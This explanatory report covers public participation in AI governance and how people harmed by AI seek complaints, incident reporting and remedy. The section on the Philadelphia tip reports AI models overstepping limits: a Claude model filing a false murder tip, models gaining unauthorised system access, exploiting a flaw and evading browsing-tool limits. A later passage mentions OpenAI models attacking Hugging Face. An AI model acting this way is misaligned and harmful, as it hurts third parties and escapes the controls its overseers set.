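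### Polls and opinion maps

An online poll records what people think before they have learned much or heard an objection. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. But polls are better than a small panel at estimating how many people hold a view, because even a perfectly random panel of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

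Deliberative Polling, the method used by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, combines the two. Organisers survey a fairly large sample, let them study and discuss the issue, and then survey them again. A control group that doesn't deliberate helps to show whether the discussion caused any change. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, as well as control groups. Colorado repealed the Act the following May, but the poll is still evidence of public opinion on the kinds of rules the Act contained.

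With opinion-mapping tools such as Polis, people write short statements and vote on each other's, and software groups those who vote alike. This can reveal statements that otherwise opposed groups both support. These tools are cheap to run and can include thousands of people, but participants don't have to read a briefing or answer objections, and when the link is open, they are whoever happens to hear about it.

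More participants won't solve either problem. In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its model Claude to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports replies from 159 countries in 70 languages, including one from a technical support specialist who had lost a job to an AI system. The interviews are useful evidence of what users experience. But the participants chose to take part and never discussed anything with each other, and interviewing only users left out people who avoid Claude.

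### What developers asked and what they changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them using Polis. This produced a "public constitution", a list of rules for training a model. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed some of the wording and trained a research model on the list. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), only one clause later went into the training of a model that Anthropic released. Still, few other exercises have such a clear path from a public suggestion to a commercial product.

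The Odyssean Institute, which designs its own process for public deliberation, criticises the quality of the list. It quotes "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that participants knew too little about language models or the purpose of the task. That principle gives an engineer almost no guidance. The institute also quotes "say when it doesn't know", but that is a good request, and it is the company's job to work out how to train a model to do it.

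In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says it describes "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". The 2023 exercise had tested whether the public could write such a document, but Anthropic presented the 2026 constitution as its own.

**OpenAI.** Also in 2023, OpenAI gave grants to ten teams to test ways of collecting the public's views on AI behaviour, from deliberative polls to community groups that tried to make models misbehave. The grants gave the teams no authority over OpenAI's models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that pilots with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

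OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

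The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, a random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against the participants' stated reasons. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI's internal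 reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the news site LLMBase, reports the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience". It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. On this account, OpenAI did what participants wanted when that meant clarifying an existing rule, but not when it meant changing one.

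OpenAI had a sensible reason for refusing tailored political content, since the participants had judged individual answers and a single tailored message looks harmless. But a mini-public could have heard from an expert on election manipulation and then voted on the rule itself. If its members had still wanted the change, OpenAI would have found it harder to say that they hadn't considered the risk.

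Meta has worked with Stanford's lab on a series of community forums. The first on generative AI, in 2023, had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues reported the results in April 2024 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* says a recurring theme in these early forums was that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

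In November 2025 Stanford widened the format to six companies: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The forum's 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if a person had to approve the final action. They wanted an agent to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

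The effect on products is hard to find. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings but no product or policy that changed because of them. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Such agreement is poor evidence of influence, because a company has nothing to change when the findings match what it already believes. In 2026 Stanford announced a second forum for later that year, with more companies and a broader scope.

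Outsiders can trace how public input affects a company's rules only if the company publishes them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), OpenAI publishes its Model Spec with a history of changes, but no detailed specification was available for models from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Participants in Meta's forums therefore couldn't compare the company's rules before and after the forums.

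### How much power the public had

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging these exercises, the Democracy Levels. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. On their scale, control passes from a company or government to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public can do | Where the exercises belong |
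|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | Anthropic's 2026 constitution, unless public input helped to shape it |
| 1 | Advise, when the company asks and on its chosen question | Anthropic's 2023 exercise; OpenAI's grants and 2025 survey; the Meta and industry-wide forums |
| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set beforehand | None |
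| 3 | Make a binding decision, within legal and technical limits | None |
| 4 | Make binding decisions in a process that starts automatically under agreed conditions | None; Meta's Oversight Board has this much power over individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public |
| 5 | Also decide when and how the public makes such decisions | None |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise between levels 0 and 1, and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 survey came closest to level 2 in one respect, because it ended with specific amendments to a published document. But OpenAI's staff and models wrote the amendments, and the company had not listed the grounds on which its reviewers could reject them. The industry-wide forum also belongs at level 1, since its participants expressed preferences that each company could interpret as it liked. The grants barely reach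 level 1, because they were mainly meant to test methods.

A level measures only power. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, asking, for example, whether participants were representative and well informed, whether they deliberated, and whether the result was specific enough to carry out. Stanford's forum did well on deliberation, but "be cautious with financial tasks" is too vague to bind anybody. OpenAI's survey produced more specific results, but its participants had not deliberated. Moving either to level 3 as it stands would be a mistake, because the company would be tied to a vague decision from the forum or a hasty one from the survey.

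A company can choose different levels for different decisions. For example, it could let the public make binding rules about how a chatbot discusses elections, keep decisions about computer security to itself, and limit the arrangement to two years. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision harms or benefits third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost.

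### Obstacles inside the companies

Some employees have wanted to go further and couldn't. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed 12 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that takes no money from technology companies. Nine worked at commercial AI laboratories and three were outside experts. The interviewees generally thought that public participation could help make AI good for society, but they described five obstacles:

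- It costs a lot of money and staff time.
- It is scattered around the company, so one team's work seldom reaches another.
- Staff worry about exploiting the people who take part.
- Companies have no incentive to be open about what they do.
- A general-purpose model has no single setting, which makes it hard to say who should take part or what to ask them.

Groves and colleagues concluded that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the laboratories. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common each obstacle is, especially as the researchers recruited through their own networks and sought people already interested in the subject. The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before any of the exercises described here.

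Later exercises have reduced some of the obstacles. Six companies in the same forum can share its cost, and OpenAI cut the labour by having models draft amendments. But OpenAI acknowledges that heavy automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process, since people find automated steps harder to follow. Its reviewers also had to weigh the public's preferences against safety policy and product changes already under way. If a company consults people after it has started changing a product, an employee who champions their advice has to persuade colleagues to redo finished work.

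The problem of setting is easier to avoid, because a company can ask about one use at a time. DoorDash, for example, could invite drivers, customers and restaurants to discuss when an AI agent may cancel a delivery driver's shift. There is no obvious group to invite for a broader question, such as how an AI system should behave.

### Market research or a first step

The Odyssean Institute says OpenAI's grant programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". It points out that the programme was advisory and had no connection to decisions about releasing models. It also argues that the call for proposals asked how AI could improve democracy when it should have asked how OpenAI could develop AI democratically. Chwalisz similarly complains that several companies keep control of the agenda and aren't bound by the answers. Such exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's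 ladder of participation.

Some of the evidence supports the charge that these exercises are market research. One of the two guiding questions that Meta gives for the industry-wide forum is where users see the most value in AI agents, which is useful for marketing. The participants also discussed safeguards, but neither guiding question was about whether companies should deploy agents at all. OpenAI's 2025 survey looks less like market research, because the company published the data and admitted refusing changes that many participants wanted. A firm doing ordinary market research would probably disclose neither the data nor the refusals.

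The usual reply is that organisations have to learn to share power gradually. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies, organisers and the public all need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They also think the levels can expose a company that claims to be more democratic than it is. Despite her criticism, Chwalisz regards the experiments as important building blocks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* adds that companies are already deploying agents and so making many of the decisions by default, which is a reason to prefer quick exercises to perfect ones.

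The argument is reasonable, but the companies have not yet moved up the scale. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists a Meta forum for every year from 2022 to 2025, and the forums on AI still only advise. Anthropic went from a publicly sourced constitution to one it describes as its own vision. OpenAI has made the most progress, moving from funding experiments to amending a published document, though its reviewers could reject any proposal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in such methods.

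A company that intends to build towards binding authority could make that intention testable. For instance, OpenAI could name one part of the Model Spec and promise that any amendment a mini-public makes to it will take effect after 60 days unless reviewers show in writing that it fails a published test of safety or feasibility. Under this level 2 arrangement, the company would keep its veto, but outsiders could count how often the company used it and judge the reasons.

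### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

Companies might take public deliberation more seriously if they didn't organise it themselves. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), a September essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the race to build AI to a stag hunt. The hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to catch a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Companies and governments would likewise gain from a shared slowdown if each could trust the others to keep to it. Such trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes.

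An assembly might be a more credible witness than evaluators who work at the companies' invitation and use the companies' definitions of danger. But its members couldn't check for themselves whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. They would depend on evaluators, and in November OpenAI gave evaluators much less access than its chief executive had promised.

A more modest proposal is to connect public deliberation to an existing body. On 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, researchers from the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the ISWE Foundation and the campaign group Connected by Data published a plan for a Citizens' Track on AI governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies explains that local assemblies and transnational deliberations would feed into international meetings through "docking points",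 where leaders would have to make room to hear, consider and engage with the results. The researchers also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and for the organisations that would link them to international bodies.

In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data had already asked for citizens' assemblies to feed into the 2027 Dialogue. The campaign can draw on earlier participatory processes on AI. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a casebook of more than 80, which involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries in five years.

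Governments have accepted something much narrower. The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open and inclusive discussions. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, along with companies, civil society groups, academics and technical experts, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That page describes plans for the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, but does not mention a citizens' track.

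The Geneva meeting ended with no negotiated outcome, the human rights group ICAAD reports, although people and organisations had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. The co-chairs later published a summary whose recurring themes included "multistakeholder engagement", according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That phrase usually means involving organisations rather than people picked by lottery. Civil society groups wrote their own account, which called for AI development to include the experience of women, Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups. That account contains no government responses, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

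The campaign has some official support. Its launch was an official side event of the Dialogue, and the Swiss foreign ministry contributed seed funding. Switzerland will also host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027, which gives the campaign a second opportunity. But official support doesn't oblige any government to listen to an assembly. According to Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*, participants in a separate Geneva meeting that week on the design of the Citizens' Track concluded that international AI bodies had yet to show how outsiders' input affects outcomes.

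Even a formal docking point would have limited effect at first, because the Dialogue makes no binding decisions. An assembly could influence what delegates discuss, and governments might use its ideas in domestic policy. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes the campaign's practical work in the meantime, which includes recommendations for the 2027 Dialogue and September workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies. Those local assemblies may achieve more in the short run, since a city council can change how it buys or uses AI without waiting for the United Nations.

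### When the majority is not at risk

A representative panel can also leave the people a system harms most with little or no say. If 1% of a city's residents claim a certain benefit, a random panel of 50 has a 60% chance of including none of them (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60). If one claimant does get a seat, the other 49 members can outvote that person.

Suppose a fraud detector saves 99 people $10 each and costs the hundredth $2,000 through a false accusation. If all 100 voted in their own interest, they would approve the system 99 to 1, even though it costs about twice as much as it saves. Deliberation can help because members who hear from someone falsely accused may change their minds, though nothing requires them to.

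OpenAI's survey had a similar problem. It concentrated on preferences participants shared, so a strong objection from a small group was unlikely to become a proposed amendment. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides and that no single default can satisfy everyone, but leaves these disagreements for future research. Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield, who helped write the Citizens' Track plan, had earlier found that evidence on public attitudes to AI under-represents the people AI affects worst.

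Organisers can reserve seats for an affected group, but on a panel of 50, the other 40 members can still outvote ten claimants. Reserved seats give the panel knowledge it would otherwise lack, not the group power to stop a proposal. A separate panel of claimants would have more influence if the decision-maker had to answer its objections in writing, or needed a majority on both panels before using a system that could do irreversible harm. Requiring both majorities could let a handful of people block something that helps thousands, so it makes more sense for decisions about home visits and arrests than for decisions about a chatbot's tone.

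None of this works for people who don't yet know that a system will affect them. Even if West Fargo had held a well-run citizens' assembly on face recognition, with seats reserved for people the software had already misidentified, Angela Lipps would not have been on it, because she lived in Tennessee and had not yet been misidentified.

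## Handling complaints, incidents and remedy

People who learn only afterwards that an AI system has affected them, as Angela Lipps did, need somewhere to take a complaint. A remedy may be a correction, compensation, an apology or a change that prevents a repeat. To get one, a harmed person has to learn that AI was involved, obtain an explanation, complain to someone who must respond, have the facts investigated, and win a decision that somebody carries out.

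Each step depends on the one before it. If p₁ to p₅ are the chances of getting through each step after completing the earlier ones, the chance of a remedy is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

In a hypothetical case, harmed people must complete five steps to get a remedy, one of which is learning that AI played a part. If they have an 80% chance of completing each step, about a third get a remedy. If only 10% learn that AI played a part and the other chances stay at 80%, about 4% get one. Even a perfect complaints office could then help no more than 10%, because the other 90% would never contact it.

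The chain is weakest for people who are not customers:

| Step | A customer | Someone who is not a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that AI played a part | Often knows which product it was | May find out from a lawyer or journalist, or never |
| Obtain an explanation | Can ask the company's support staff | May not know which company to ask |
| Complain | Has an account and a contract to point to | Has neither |
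| Have the facts investigated | The company can look up the account | Must first persuade whoever holds the records |
| Receive a remedy | Can get a refund or a corrected account | Usually needs a regulator, a court or the company's goodwill |

A company that studies its own complaints can therefore overlook these people. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a study by Google researchers (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), makes this point and looks for harms on Reddit instead. The researchers used a language model to flag about 575,000 of 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 as being about AI harms. They checked 50 of the flagged posts by hand and found that 70% were about AI harms, so the true number may be nearer 400,000.

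The model was least reliable at identifying who was using the AI tool, with only 67% of its labels correct. Reddit posts can reveal a new kind of harm early, but they are therefore a poor guide to how many of the victims are bystanders. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and nobody is obliged to reply to their posts.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

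On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

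The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. The police did not explain why, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story carried by 102.5 The Bone. The tip lacked a name and telephone number, so it is unclear whether the filter would have caught one that included them.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it. Most accounts say the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, but Futurism's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) and a note in Anthropic's report give 8 October. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Detection took up nearly nine-tenths of that delay, so a rule requiring prompt notice after discovery would have saved a few days at most.

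The police could not have started the process themselves. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they learned of the tip only after Anthropic contacted them and they found it in their records. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the organisations had not noticed.

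On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. The public knows about the Philadelphia case because the city's police department issued its own statement.

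Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It said of the tip that the model appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. The police could confirm that the tip existed and when it arrived, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the instructions and the model's apparent purpose. Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification, which his organisation carries out.

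Anthropic stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests, and said it was changing its training. These remedies could prevent a repeat if they work, but the company investigated itself and chose the remedies. The police could meet its representatives and demand stronger safeguards, and their complaint made national news because it came from the police.

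A private person would have had much less influence. Suppose a detective had received the tip and questioned a man living on the street it named. The man would not have been Anthropic's customer, and nobody would have had reason to tell him about a language model before late September. The victim's relatives also had an interest, but the department did not publicly identify the case, so families with an unsolved murder on the site could not tell from the news whether the tip concerned theirs.

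### Complaints and explanations in European law

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The complainant does not have to be a customer, or even someone the system harmed. But the regulator only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. If a harmful system complies with the Act, the regulator has no infringement to pursue.

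Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict the right, which matters most in policing.

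Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the amendment that postponed impact assessments to 2 December 2027 also postponed the duty, in Article 26, to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them. For 16 months, Europeans may have a right to ask about a system that nobody has to tell them about. A deployer could also argue that Article 86 has little effect until the rules on classifying high-risk systems apply.

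Data protection law partly fills this gap. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court would have to weigh that claim. She was a customer of neither company, so the case is a helpful precedent for outsiders. But the right covers only fully automated decisions, and companies can argue that a human made the final choice.

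Neither right would have helped much in Philadelphia's position. No one used the model to help make a decision about a person, so there was no decision to explain. A complaint under Article 85 would have had to identify a breach of the Act, which is hard for someone who has seen only three sentences on a web form.

### Which incidents developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also send reports to the office. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 fits none of them comfortably:

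| What the law counts | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing reported on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | The developer lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
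| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | It began during an evaluation, and the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception |

That last exclusion is narrower than the blanket exclusion for evaluations that Goyal, Cen and Ho describe, because a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to elicit deception. A regulator could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report. The attack also led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the ABC News story in 102.5 The Bone.

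The Philadelphia tip fit the definition even less, because it injured nobody and could not plausibly have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's disclosure therefore went beyond what SB 53 required.

Europe's broader definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California could widen its own by basing it on what happened outside the company, whether or not the model was being tested. The obvious objection is that models browsing the web may fill in thousands of forms by mistake, and an emergency office that receives a report on each will miss the important ones.

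Separating the duty to tell the state from the duty to tell the victim would reduce this problem. European data protection law already does something similar. An organisation that discovers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In the Philadelphia case, a 72-hour limit would have brought the news forward from 7 October to 1 October. To shorten the 72 days before that, a law would have to require developers to review what their models do on other people's websites.

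Under California's SB 53, affected people learn little even about incidents that must be reported. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be candid, but someone harmed in a reported incident may never learn that the report exists.

### Staff who report concerns

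Employees can see failures that outsiders cannot see, or may not see until months later. SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting the company's violations of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to a manager with authority over the matter, a federal authority or the state attorney general. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

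These provisions probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reports that a chatbot is harming teenagers, because the danger is not catastrophic as the law defines it. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, including employees who report a suspected breach of any law to a government agency. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist.

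These limits matter in disputes such as the one over researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Under SB 53, a dismissed researcher would have to show that they held a protected job, made a protected report and lost the job at least partly because of the report. The company would then have to meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard helps only people who meet the earlier requirements, and a lawsuit may take years while the danger they reported continues.

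Protecting staff mainly repairs the first and fourth steps of the chain, by revealing problems and supplying evidence. It gives the harmed person no remedy, and they may not even get information if a report stays inside the company.

### Who obtains redress and who goes to court

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on what happens after AI harm. It covers 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies maintained by volunteers, and records who did what afterwards. The most common response, in 51% of incidents, was a statement by the organisation or person responsible, which could be an apology or a denial. Somebody investigated in 34% of incidents.

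Xiao and colleagues report that 15% of incidents led to some form of remedy, a category that combines compensation with fines, criminal charges and dismissals. Sweden's privacy authority, for example, fined the national police for using Clearview AI's software, but a fine goes to the state. This reference defines remedy more narrowly, by what the harmed person receives, so the more relevant figure is the one for compensation, which appeared in 65 incidents, or 6%.

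The count of lawsuits shows who uses the courts. Somebody took legal action in 176 incidents, and in a few of them more than one kind of claimant did:

| Who took legal action | Incidents | Share of the 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 84 | 48% |
| Advocacy groups | 44 | 25% |
| Affected non-users | 27 | 15% |
| Regulators and government bodies | 23 | 13% |

Users went to court about three times as often as non-users. This doesn't prove that non-users are less willing or able to sue, because the study doesn't report how many incidents harmed each group. But non-users seem to have few alternatives to a lawsuit, which is the slowest and most expensive way to get an answer. Apart from the 27 incidents in which they went to court, they appear almost only in public protests, in about six incidents, and they started none of the investigations.

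Xiao and colleagues also conclude that regulators' cases are far more likely than private ones to lead to concrete consequences. One likely reason is that regulators can choose cases they expect to win. Regulators can also get relief for people who have no contract with the company. In one case the study mentions, job applicants harmed by inaccurate background checks from General Information Services and a subsidiary received $10.5 million in relief after the US consumer finance regulator acted. The study calls these applicants customers, but employers usually buy such checks.

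All these percentages are rough. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it misses harms that never became news and settlements that stayed private. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify most of the incidents, and it matched human coders on 87% of actions and 79% of the people or bodies behind them. An error rate of 13% is large compared with a category that covers only 6% of incidents. The true rate of compensation among all people harmed by AI could be well below 6%, because people who never learn that AI played a part can't make the news by complaining about it.

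The Dutch students who got their fines back are a clear exception, since most did not have to sue.

### Character.AI in court and in bankruptcy

Character.AI ran a service where people talked to AI companions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become emotionally attached to one of its chatbots. She had not used the service herself, but the law lets a parent sue over a child's death. Other families later brought similar cases.

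Courts can bring out information that a complaints office cannot. Garcia's complaint put extracts from her son's conversations on the public record, though they were one side's evidence. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively designed product. Google, which had close ties to the company, remained a defendant. Once a case gets this far, the parties can demand each other's internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

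A trial might have made much of that material public, but Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial about their children's deaths, but it left other parents without a finding on whether the design was defective. It therefore meets the four-part test's requirement for a consequence but not its requirement for an independent judgement.

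On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. In the United States a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid claims for injury then usually wait behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets, and behind the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Whatever remains is shared in proportion to the size of each claim:

payment = claim × money left ÷ total of remaining claims

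In early December a buyer won the auction for the company's platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that $12 million of this goes to lenders and costs and that the remaining claims total $200 million. Someone with a valid $5 million claim would then receive $500,000, or ten cents on the dollar. A buyer in such a sale can often acquire the business free of old claims, so the service may continue under an owner who owes nothing to the people harmed before the sale.

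If an AI developer is insolvent, claimants can still pursue a solvent defendant such as Google if they can show that it shares responsibility, or the developer's insurer if the developer had suitable cover. Lawmakers could require high-risk developers to carry liability insurance, so that a small company's failure does not wipe out its victims' claims. Insurers would need to price harms they have little experience of, and expensive cover would be harder on start-ups than on Google.

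The company's records are valuable too. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In announcing the auction, Character.AI said that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That exception protects children's privacy, but their chats may also be evidence, so a court should have them preserved for claimants before anyone deletes them.

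Closing the service would also have hurt some people. Rowe and colleagues found growing discussion on Reddit of grief over discontinued AI companions. A companion's design may therefore harm the users who depend on it most, and its removal may harm them again, but a bankruptcy court has no particular reason to consult them.

### An ombudsman

Because lawsuits are slow and a company's own complaints office is not independent, several writers have proposed permanent bodies to handle AI harms. One is an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates individual complaints for free. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain explore an AI ombudsman similar to its existing ombudsmen.

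The strongest model is Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which financial firms fund. It can require a firm to hand over information and can award compensation up to a limit. Its final decision binds the firm if the complainant accepts it, and a complainant who doesn't can still go to court. The service also accepts complaints from some people who were never the firm's customers, such as people whose data a credit reference agency holds. An AI ombudsman could accept complaints from anyone an AI system misidentifies, scores or rejects.

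Australia's experience shows the limits of an ombudsman who can recommend changes but not order them. From 2015 its government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to calculate welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and published a report in 2017 that called for fairer treatment and clearer communication. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. An AI ombudsman would need the power to compel evidence and order a remedy, and staff who can judge whether the evidence is complete.

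The main objection to an ombudsman is that it waits for complaints, and people who don't know that AI affected them will not complain. It would help if the ombudsman could open cases without a complaint and order a deployer to find everyone affected by the same fault, since the fault behind one successful complaint may have affected thousands of other people.

### An accident investigator

An accident investigator finds out why something went wrong and recommends changes. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. The transport board can subpoena documents and testimony. It cannot fine anyone or order changes, but the US transport department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

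In March 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The board blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. Herzberg was not Uber's customer, and her relatives did not have to prove anything before the investigation began.

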